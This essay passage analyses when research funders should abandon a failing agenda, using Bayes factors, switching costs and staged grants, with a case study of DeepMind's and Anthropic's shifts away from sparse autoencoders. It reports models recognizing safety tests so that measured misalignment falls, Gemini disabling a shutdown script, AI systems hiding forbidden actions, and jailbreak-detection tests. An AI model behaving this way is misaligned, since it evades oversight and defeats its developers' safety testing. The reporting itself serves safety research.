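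A research group with one agenda is in a similar position, since dropping the agenda may mean closing the group. A foundation with several possible grantees should be able to decide more like an established drug company, as long as it doesn't leave the decision to the group itself.

Researchers disagree about why people exit late. Elfenbein and colleagues point to overly optimistic beliefs, and Musshoff and colleagues found that more risk-averse farmers left earlier. But *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?*, a thesis based on an online experiment with 422 adults, challenges the idea that optimism and attitudes to risk explain when people close a failing business. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* suggests another cause: people come to value options less when they haven't been choosing them. If so, a foundation could judge its incumbent agenda realistically and still stay too long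 because it underrates the alternatives.

### Telling good reasons from attachment

A funder needs to know how much of its case for staying depends on the switching cost. In the five-year example with a decisive test, the threshold for p was 1/7 for the foundation and 2/7 for a newcomer with no agenda yet. If p is above 2/7, the foundation would choose the agenda again today. If p is between 1/7 and 2/7, only the switching cost justifies staying, so someone outside the team should check the estimate of that cost. If p is below 1/7, anyone who still wants to stay should have to name something the calculation left out.

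If the case for staying depends on a coming test, the foundation should write down what the test is, which AI system it will use, when the results are due, and what result would end the funding. If the team can't name such a result, the foundation should do the calculation as if there were no test, which raises the threshold for p from 1/7 to 2/5.

*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses "quick-kill" strategies, with which drug developers try to decide earlier whether to end a project. In the model in *Torching the Haystack* (2013), ending weak projects early lowers expected costs, shortens the expected time to market and raises productivity. Researchers can do the equivalent by starting with the experiment most likely to show that the agenda is a dead end. This helps only if the experiment is reliable enough, since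 a poor one would lead them to abandon good agendas too.

The foundation should also get estimates of the switching cost and the Bayes factor from people with no stake in the decision, and see whether those estimates change the answer. Supporters of the alternative have a stake too, so they don't qualify.

Outside judgments can lead people to quit. Howell (2017), in *Learning from Feedback*, used data from 96 competitions for new ventures, some of which privately told entrants how they ranked. Negative feedback made losing entrants about 26 percent more likely to abandon their ventures. This suggests that many founders didn't already know how their ventures compared with others, though it doesn't prove that those who quit were right to do so.

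If a foundation's estimates are unbiased, the revisions it makes at later reviews should average about zero across many agendas. A foundation that has lowered its estimates for most of the agendas it funds has probably been too optimistic about them, and its current estimates are probably too high as well. One agenda isn't enough to show this, because even an unbiased estimate will keep falling if the agenda's premise is false.

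A foundation that feels pressure to switch can ask whether it would still want the alternative if the offer stayed open for another year. If it wouldn't, it should estimate how likely the alternative is to disappear and redo the calculation with that probability before switching.

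## How AI safety organizations have changed course

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both built teams for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal calculations to work out how it reaches its answers. The two teams moved about a year apart toward work with nearer-term uses in safety, and each has published its reasons.

Much of their earlier work relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a latent, would match one concept. According to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic used an SAE to extract interpretable concepts from a one-layer model in October 2023 and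 from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024.

### Google DeepMind reduces its work on sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. That year, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's own activity at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this seemed true, but that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality and that SAEs could be useful anyway. If Nanda was right, a poor reconstruction was likely whether or not SAEs would turn out to be useful, so the estimate was little evidence either way (a Bayes factor close to 1).

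The team then looked for a more informative test. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published the results in March 2025, less than nine months after Bushnaq opened the page with that measurement.

The task was to recognize prompts that ask for help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safety training) disguises the request. The researchers trained classifiers on prompts with four jailbreaks and tested them on prompts from other sources with two new jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE latents to handle the new prompts better than a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole list of numbers. With that much information,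 the probe might learn accidental clues.

| What the classifier could use | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The model's full internal activity (linear probe) | Nearly perfect, including on new jailbreaks |
| One SAE latent | Failed even on the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on new ones |
| SAE latents, after extra training of the SAE on chat data | Closed only about half the gap with the linear probe |
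| The SAE's reconstruction of the full activity | Significantly worse than the linear probe on new prompts |

The last result suggests that the SAE was discarding information the task required. But Smith and colleagues gave reasons to treat the failure as weaker evidence against SAEs. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. They had also become less confident that a good SAE should have done better on new prompts. Both points make the failure more likely even if SAEs are sound, and so reduce its Bayes factor. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to find accidental clues in the data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removing those clues may have helped the linear probe.

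Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They decided to reduce SAE research because other groups had also found negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried SAEs on other classification tasks and found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental clues and poor-quality data. Two more studies reported poor results for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity). The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

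They gave no probabilities, so we know only that their threshold lay somewhere between one careful negative result, which was not enough, and four negative results with a shortage of successes, which were. If the four results were independent and each had a Bayes factor of 2, their combined factor would be 16. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both classification studies, so the second may have added less. If it added a factor of only 1.2, the total would be 9.6. In the earlier five-year example, leaving required a factor of 6 if no decisive test was coming and 24 if one was, so either total would justify leaving only if no such test was coming. None was in sight for SAEs. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against, and Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

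The team kept SAEs as a tool for debugging datasets and investigating puzzling behavior. It said it might return to SAE research if it saw an especially important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the method's core problems. It set no figure or date for these conditions, so two members of the team could disagree about whether SAEs had met them.

### What the team would have done differently

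In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described what the team thought were significant tactical errors in this work. For much of 2024, the team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of latents, and had improved those scores without knowing how good they had to be. It felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 result, it had learned little about whether SAEs would work. It learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

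The harmful-intent test used about 8,900 prompts and an open model for which the team had already trained SAEs. A similar test in early 2024 might have saved months, although the team would have had to use less developed SAEs, and a failure would have been easier to dismiss.

Later research supports the complaint about reconstruction scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. A funder who saw only the variance figure would have been far too optimistic. Real language models may organize concepts differently from the artificial data, so the recovery rate doesn't directly apply to them.

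### DeepMind leaves full reverse-engineering

In the December 2025 account, the team also announced a broader change. Over the previous year, it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chose safety problems where experience with model internals might help, and measured progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. In September, Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

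The case for the change was that the old agenda had disappointed the team and the alternative had improved. Sparse autoencoders still made large reconstruction errors, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled one of their parts, which made experiments hard to interpret. The methods also worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. Meanwhile, newer models behaved in ways that earlier ones didn't, such as recognizing safety tests, so there was more to study. Researchers had also become better at training a known flaw into a model, which lets them check whether a method finds it.

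The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The measured rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero, but only because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by steering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best steering method came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite the field's years of work on them. Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, with this case and called it influential.

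The Sonnet result can't have started the change, because Anthropic released the model in late September 2025, six months after Google DeepMind had cut back on SAEs. It is better evidence for staying with the new approach than for the original decision to move. Similarly, the DeepMind team now considers the apparent impact of its new work a stronger argument than its original reasons. A funder reading such an account should ask which reasons the organization had when it changed course.

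The team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't claim it is impossible. It argues that an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact through practical tasks. This argument meets a lower standard than showing the agenda to be a dead end, but that standard is the right one for a funder with a limited budget. The argument also depends on the time horizon. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in two to five years. But it would prefer research with frequent feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks such research makes faster progress.

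### Objections to the new approach

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that the search for measurable benefits steers researchers away from the most important discoveries. The critic said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements could be enough should generally favor them.

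This disagreement is mostly about whether AI safety needs a scientific breakthrough. If it does, a long record of small successes on practical tasks is weak evidence that the field is getting closer to one. A negative result for SAEs on one task is also weak evidence that people can never understand a network fully.

Another critic, who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of safety problems, thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture that deferred too much to a few prominent researchers. If that is right, much of the field stayed too long because its members adopted one another's optimism, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

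*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more narrowly that, because interpretability research has overhead that simpler methods don't, judging it only by practical tasks will favor work that beats those methods over work that produces understanding. DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. The team also accepts that a practical task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

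A simple method is sometimes enough to explain a model's behavior. When the team investigated why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, it first read the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without using the more demanding methods that study a model's internals.

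### What the change cost

DeepMind published no estimate of its switching cost, but it listed the skills that carried over, including altering a model's internal activity, investigating one behavior in depth, and testing rival explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The same people could apply those skills to neighboring problems, and their trained SAEs remained available. These facts suggest that starting on the new problems took little effort, though they don't show how much work the team lost while its members learned new topics.

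A foundation that wanted a grantee to stop working on SAEs would probably face a higher switching cost than DeepMind did. DeepMind could move salaried staff to other projects, and they kept their colleagues, computing resources and access to the company's models. A small nonprofit that existed to improve SAEs might have to replace its staff or close. Evidence strong enough to justify the switch for DeepMind could therefore have been too weak to justify it for the nonprofit's funder, even if both had the same beliefs about SAEs.

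DeepMind's team also changed course in stages. It cut back on one method in March 2025 and described its departure from the wider agenda about nine months later. In between, it tried several alternatives, including comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and studying models that reason before they answer.

### Time limits on exploration

DeepMind's team now applies a stopping rule to exploratory projects. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and then look for a task that would test whether their findings are real. The team aims for a clear signal within two weeks and drops directions that show no promise. Researchers who want more time should set a new limit, but only once. The team also advises them to talk to someone outside the project at the deadline.

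How much a researcher can learn from a failed two-week trial depends on how quickly good ideas usually show results. Suppose a good direction has a 60 percent chance of producing encouraging results within two weeks, and a dead end has a 10 percent chance. A trial without such results then gives a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, against the direction. A researcher who began at even odds would now give the direction a 31 percent chance of being good, and a second failure would lower that to 16 percent if the two trials were independent. If a good direction had only a 20 percent chance of producing encouraging results that soon, the Bayes factor would be about 1.1, and two weeks would be too short to learn much.

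One successful Anthropic project would have failed DeepMind's test. A team led by Jack Lindsey spent a month or two studying what a model's "Assistant" character is, with no clear goal. The team eventually found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to that character, which led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research.

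DeepMind's explanation is that Lindsey's team has unusually good research judgment and early access to new models, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. That is a sensible reason for a longer limit, but most groups would like to think it applies to them, so a funder could ask how often a group's earlier explorations have led to a result that someone else could check.

Researchers can also drop a failing method without giving up the question. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the DeepMind team supervised, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading clue that appeared in all of its training data. Several methods failed before they found one that worked. The test of success stayed much the same throughout, so each failure helped them choose the next method. A funder who took the early failures as evidence against the whole project would have ended it too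 soon.

### Anthropic changes direction later

Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence and kept going. In October 2024 its team compared classifiers built from SAE latents with ones built from a model's raw activity, much as DeepMind later did. In March 2025, the month DeepMind announced its cutback, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes to produce one response and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

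A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ambitious goal in an essay, comparing it to an extremely accurate MRI scan of a model's inner workings. He wrote that the goal had often felt very distant, but that several recent breakthroughs suggested the field was on the right track and might succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

Within about two months, the two companies drew opposite conclusions about closely related work. They may have disagreed about its prospects, as Amodei's essay suggests. But Anthropic may also have had a higher switching cost or weaker alternatives. As the earlier examples of hysteresis show, two organizations with identical beliefs can both be right to keep different agendas. Neither company published the estimates needed to distinguish these explanations.

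Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially toward work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study how models think at other levels of detail.

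Lindsey argues that safety work now has a more urgent need for methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so developers need to better understand what a model learns from it.

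None of these reasons requires the old agenda to have failed. A team can believe as strongly as before that full understanding is possible and still leave because the alternative has become more valuable. A Bayes factor against the old agenda would not reflect this change, since it measures only the evidence about that agenda's premise. The decision depends on how much more valuable the alternative is, which Lindsey does not estimate.

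How long that lead will last also matters. If models keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down, the need for other ways to monitor them will grow. The need to investigate particular incidents could be shorter-lived. It would justify a permanent change of agenda only if incidents kept happening or the methods had other uses.

Lindsey doesn't report the switching cost. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes. Anthropic has not abandoned SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new version developed in the company's fellows program, which brings in outside researchers temporarily.

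### Why some researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders

Many people have stayed with the agendas that DeepMind left. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse-engineering neural networks. The most common defense of SAEs is that the negative results tested them on the wrong kind of problem.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be less effective when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Researchers can then collect examples of it and train a simple classifier. They can't do this for concepts they haven't thought of, and Peng and colleagues consider SAEs especially powerful for finding such concepts. Their proposed uses include auditing AI systems for unexpected behavior.

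DeepMind reached a similar conclusion. The team credits SAEs with helping researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model. It still cut back its SAE research, because it didn't think these uses justified how much work the field was putting into SAEs. The two sides therefore agree about most of the evidence but disagree about how much a tool for discovery is worth.

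The distinction also makes the negative results weaker evidence against SAEs. Detecting harmful intent, removing known information and steering toward a chosen behavior all start from a concept that researchers have already identified. A fourth failure of that kind would add little evidence about whether SAEs can discover unknown concepts. To test Peng and colleagues' claim, a funder would need to compare how well SAEs and other methods find something the researchers didn't know was there, as in the hidden-goal exercise.

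Some defenders think SAEs themselves can still improve. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports negative results of its own, but calls it reasonable for anyone with a promising direction to keep working on a more ambitious version of SAEs. It distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great. Smith and colleagues were also encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training method that made substantial progress on two known flaws. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes being told that SAEs don't work and that it would be better to work on something else, and considers this an overcorrection.

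For a funder, the condition about a promising direction matters most. The 2025 results barely weaken the case for funding a group that can name a flaw in current SAEs, explain its cause and propose a test of the fix. A plan to improve reconstruction scores is a weaker case, because those scores were a poor guide to usefulness even before the negative results appeared.

### A return to single neurons

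Researchers studied individual neurons before they turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In September 2022, Anthropic used small artificial models to explain why a network might pack several unrelated concepts into one neuron, an effect called superposition. If superposition is common, neurons are a poor unit of analysis, and researchers need something like an SAE to separate the concepts.

Four years later, some researchers are questioning that premise. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who took part in the early research that made superposition prominent. Cammarata now argues that neurons often look messy because of weak tools or older model designs. In an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary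 mixtures. SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

If this hypothesis holds up, understanding a whole network could be far easier than researchers assumed, and the ambitious agenda that DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from would look more promising. Africa calls the hypothesis a working one and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

Ten days before Lindsey's update, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellows program, published practical tests of the same idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons also helped show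 that most of the unlearning methods in the study appeared to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

Returning to neurons takes little extra work because they are already part of the model. An SAE has to be trained first, which takes considerable compute, while Shone and Dunlap could choose neurons with a simple search or with a Claude agent that read automated descriptions of what each neuron does. A funder who dropped neuron research in 2022 and never looked at it again would still be relying on a judgment made with older models and without those tools.

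## Moving part of the money and keeping a way back

So far, the foundation has had to either keep its whole budget on the incumbent agenda or move all of it to the alternative. Most funders can also move part of the money or spread the move over several years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the switching cost changes with the size and speed of the move.

### Why some moves should be large and others gradual

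Some switching costs are about the same for a small move as for a large one. *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996) gives the example of an economics department, which has to advertise, handle applications and send interviewers to a conference whether it wants one assistant professor or six. Other switching costs more than double when the move is made twice as fast. A senior researcher who can train two newcomers a year alongside other work may get almost nothing else done when training six.

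Suppose the alternative is certain to yield 0.1 units a year more than the incumbent for five years, and moving a share of the budget earns that share of the gain. The table compares two kinds of switching cost. A fixed cost is 0.5 for a move of any size. A rising cost is 0.5 × s² for moving a share s in one year, so moving the whole budget in one year costs 0.5 and moving half costs 0.125.

| Plan | Extra output | Net gain, fixed cost | Net gain, rising cost |
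| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything now | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half now and half next year | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.20 |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in successive years | 0.40 | −1.60 | 0.25 |

With the fixed cost, the foundation should wait until the alternative is further ahead and then move everything at once. With the rising cost, it should start now, and the plan in the last row is best. If the cost were proportional to the amount moved, spreading out the move would save nothing.

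Hamermesh and Pfann trace the popularity of the squared cost in economics to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer, where it was used only as an approximation. Later researchers kept it because it made the mathematics easier. Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, checked it against monthly records from seven plants of a large US company. Employment stayed the same when output changed a little and jumped when output changed a lot. Total employment across many such plants can still change smoothly, so a gradual shift in a whole field's funding doesn't show that individual funders moved gradually.

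Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, found that a mixture of cost types best fits plant-level data on capital investment. A foundation's costs are probably mixed too. In Hamermesh's model with both a fixed and a rising cost, a firm ignores small changes. After a large change it adjusts gradually, but stops before reaching the level it would choose if adjustment were free.

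A foundation can also let grants expire, much as a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave. If a third of its grants ended now and another third in each of the next two years, moving the money as it became free would earn 0.40 in the example above, 0.10 less than moving everything now. But waiting could avoid most of the foundation's estimated 0.15 cost of leaving. It wouldn't reduce the cost of hiring for the alternative, which may be larger. Hamermesh and Pfann very tentatively conclude from accounting studies that hiring costs firms more than separations do.

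### What a small continuing team is worth

In the five-year case, the incumbent yields 1 unit a year if its premise is true and nothing otherwise, while the alternative yields 0.5 a year for certain. One year's work on the incumbent ends in a decisive test. If a tenth of the budget is enough to run that test, the foundation could move the other nine tenths now and decide what to do with the whole budget when the result arrives.

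If K is proportional to the money moved, moving nine tenths costs 0.45 in either direction. In the first year, the foundation pays 0.45, gets 0.45 from the alternative and expects 0.1p from the small team, where p is the probability that the premise is true. If the test succeeds, it moves the nine tenths back and gets 4 − 0.45 = 3.55 over the remaining four years. If the test fails, it moves the last tenth to the alternative and gets 2 − 0.05 = 1.95. The plan is therefore worth 1.95 + 1.7p, compared with 1.5 + 3.5p for keeping everything on the incumbent for a year and 2 for leaving entirely.

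The table starts from the foundation's original 80 percent and adds independent bad results, each with a Bayes factor of 3.

| Bad results | p | Keep everything for a year | Move nine tenths | Leave entirely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.57 | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.66 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.56 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

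Moving nine tenths of the money is the best plan when p is between 1/34 and 1/4. The foundation therefore needs a Bayes factor of 12 to justify moving most of it, half the 24 it needed when it could only stay or leave. It needs a factor of 132 to justify closing the small team as well.

This advantage almost disappears if every move costs 0.5 regardless of size. Moving nine tenths is then worth 1.75 + 1.8p, which beats both other plans only when p is between about 0.139 and 0.147. A funder whose main switching cost is a long search for someone to lead the new work should therefore expect little benefit from splitting the budget.

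The plan also fails if a tenth of the budget is too small to learn anything. The team might need a certain amount of computing power, or two specialists who can't each work a tenth of their time. A team that never produces a test result is worth 0.5p over five years, and the other nine tenths of the budget are worth 1.8. After three bad results the total is 1.86, which is less than the value of either keeping all the money in place for a year or leaving.

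If the smallest useful team needs a share s of the budget, and K is again proportional, the plan is worth 2 − 0.5s + (1.5 + 2s)p. When p is below 1/4, leaving more of the budget on the incumbent lowers this value, so the foundation should keep only the smallest team that can run the test, or none. With s = 0.5, that team is worth keeping if p is above 1/10. A small team may also be slower. If a tenth of the budget could run the test but needed two years, moving nine tenths would be best only for p between 1/13 and 2/11.

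Nearly all of the small team's value comes from the chance to bring the money back. After three bad results, moving nine tenths of the money would be worth 1.995 if the foundation would never return, even after a successful test. This is slightly less than the value of leaving. The foundation should therefore check that its board would approve a return before it keeps a small team.

Being able to return has limited value, though. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Metric Switching Costs*, Guha and Munagala study a player with a limited budget for trials and switches. They show that a policy that never returns to an option it has left can still guarantee a constant fraction of the best achievable reward. When the aim is to pick the best option after a trial period, their method guarantees nearly a quarter of that reward. In the foundation's example, leaving for good after three bad results yields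 2 of a possible 2.17 units, or 92 percent.

### Making the move and the return cheaper

A lower K helps more with partial moves than with complete ones. If K were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the factor needed to leave entirely when no partial move is available would fall only from 24 to 22. The factor needed to move nine tenths of the money would fall from 12 to 8, so two bad results would be enough.

Staff and tools that serve several agendas lower the cost of switching to a new agenda and of switching back. A funder can pay for software that works with many models, or hire an engineer for a group of related projects instead of one. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* points out that scientists who adapt gradually can keep using their skills and contacts, and can avoid some of the effort of learning a new field by working with experts in it. A joint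 project with such experts before most of the money moves would let scientists do both.

A final grant can lower the cost of returning. It might pay for documenting failed experiments, keeping code and data usable, and employing one part-time researcher who could rebuild the team. Suppose a grant of $200,000, or 0.05 units at the foundation's prices, would cut the cost of returning from 0.5 to 0.2 units. The grant saves 0.3 units only if the foundation returns, so it is worth making if the chance of returning is above one in six.

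Staged grants make a research agenda easier to abandon, because a grant that ends at an agreed test doesn't have to be cancelled. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews models in which a funder can't see how hard a researcher is working. If a project needs an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, the best design has two stages, with a soft deadline for the first and a hard deadline for the second. A foundation could set a review date that it is willing to extend, followed by a fixed final date.

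If nobody knows whether the project is feasible, the reward for success shouldn't grow over time, because a growing reward lets researchers gain by delaying the work. To encourage researchers to choose a risky project over a safe one, the funder has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. An agreed test should therefore define what counts as a failure of the agenda, while allowing for experiments that fail along the way.

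These models assume that the funder can promise rewards that depend on results, but research grants seldom offer such rewards. Carnehl and colleagues suggest making access to later grants depend on earlier performance instead. That works poorly if researchers can easily get money elsewhere or rarely need outside funding.

### What longer and larger grants change

Grant terms seem to have only a small effect on what researchers choose to do. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered 4,175 US professors an imaginary grant with a randomly chosen value ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). Each professor picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow.

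Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Larger grants led professors to expand ongoing projects. Smaller ones led them to pursue new directions, although this result was weaker after the researchers adjusted for the number of effects they had tested. Realistic changes of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length changed the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

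The professors also cared more about money than time. On average, they would give up only about $57,000, or 7 percent of the typical grant offered, for an extra year to spend the rest. The questions were hypothetical, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey, although respondents resembled non-respondents on the available measures.

Myers and Tham also discuss a study of elite biomedical scientists. Those with grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, changed direction more often than comparable scientists with NIH grants. They also produced more papers that were highly cited and more that were rarely cited. But HHMI's grants are larger, longer and less restrictive, so the comparison can't show which of these features mattered.

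Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably affect who applies more than how a given researcher works. If a foundation wants its current grantees to explore the alternative, enlarging or extending their grants would probably do little. A small separate grant for the new work is more consistent with the survey, and would also show which grantees want to move.

### The value of a promise to stay

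Researchers have less reason to spend a year learning specialized methods if their funder is known to leave easily. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, agree that tolerating failure can make people more willing to try something new. But a funder who promises tolerance gives up some of the value of being able to stop, which makes risky projects less attractive to fund. In their model, tolerant investors choose less radical projects. If all investors compete for entrepreneurs by promising tolerance, the most radical projects may get no money.

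Suppose a new foundation is choosing between the reliable alternative, worth 2.5 over five years, and an uncertain agenda with a 40 percent chance of yielding 1 a year. A year's work would show whether the uncertain agenda succeeds. Both cost the same to set up. The table shows what the uncertain agenda is worth if the foundation promises to fund it for a minimum time, even after a bad result.

| Minimum commitment | Value at a 40 percent chance of success | Chance of success needed to match the one-year plan |
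| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.9 | 40 percent |
| 2 years | 2.6 | 47.5 percent |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 53 percent |

If a two-year promise attracted better researchers and raised the chance of success to 50 percent, the foundation should make it. If the promise had no effect on who joined, it would leave the foundation 0.3 units worse off. A three-year promise that also had no effect on who joined would make the reliable agenda the better choice, so the foundation would never fund the uncertain one.

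The foundation may be able to reassure researchers without committing to the agenda, for instance by guaranteeing their salaries for six months after a failed test while they look for other work. That raises the cost of leaving, but by less than another year of full funding would.

### When several funders wait for each other

Inertia can be useful when funders start on different agendas. In the five-year case at p = 0.3, the foundation on the uncertain agenda and the one on the reliable alternative should both stay. The first expects 2.55 units. If the second can see the test result and switch when it is good, it expects 2.95, for a combined 5.50. If both had started on the uncertain agenda, they would expect a combined 5.10, and if both had started on the reliable one, they would stay and get 5.00. The variety helps because the first foundation's test produces information that the second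 would act on. If the results stayed private, most of the benefit would be lost.

Inertia does more harm when all funders already back the same agenda. Suppose both foundations back the reliable agenda and p is 0.6. Either would enter the uncertain agenda if it were the only funder, because entering is worth 3.1 and staying 2.5. But a foundation that waits while the other runs the test expects 3.4. So each prefers that the other go first, and if both wait, they get 2.5 each.

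Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyze a general version of this problem, in which players learn from one another's experiments. In every equilibrium where the players' choices depend only on their current beliefs, they experiment too little. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Bandits in the lab* and found behavior consistent with free-riding on others' experiments. They also saw "lonely pioneers" and more frequent switching than the most efficient equilibrium predicts, so a field may be less firmly stuck than the theory suggests.

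A small test greatly reduces the incentive to wait for someone else to act. If a tenth of one foundation's budget were enough for the test, and K scaled with the amount moved, running it would be worth 3.37 to that foundation at p = 0.6, almost as much as the 3.4 from letting someone else do it. A lone funder on the reliable agenda should then pay for the test whenever p is above about 9 percent, compared with 43 percent for moving its whole budget.

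Both calculations assume that the money to expand will be there if the test succeeds. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in related work that investors choose less innovative projects when they doubt that others will provide later funding. Giving a project more money up front protects it against this risk, but makes the option to stop less valuable. Foundations that share the cost of a test could instead agree beforehand how much each will contribute if the test succeeds, and release that money only if it does.
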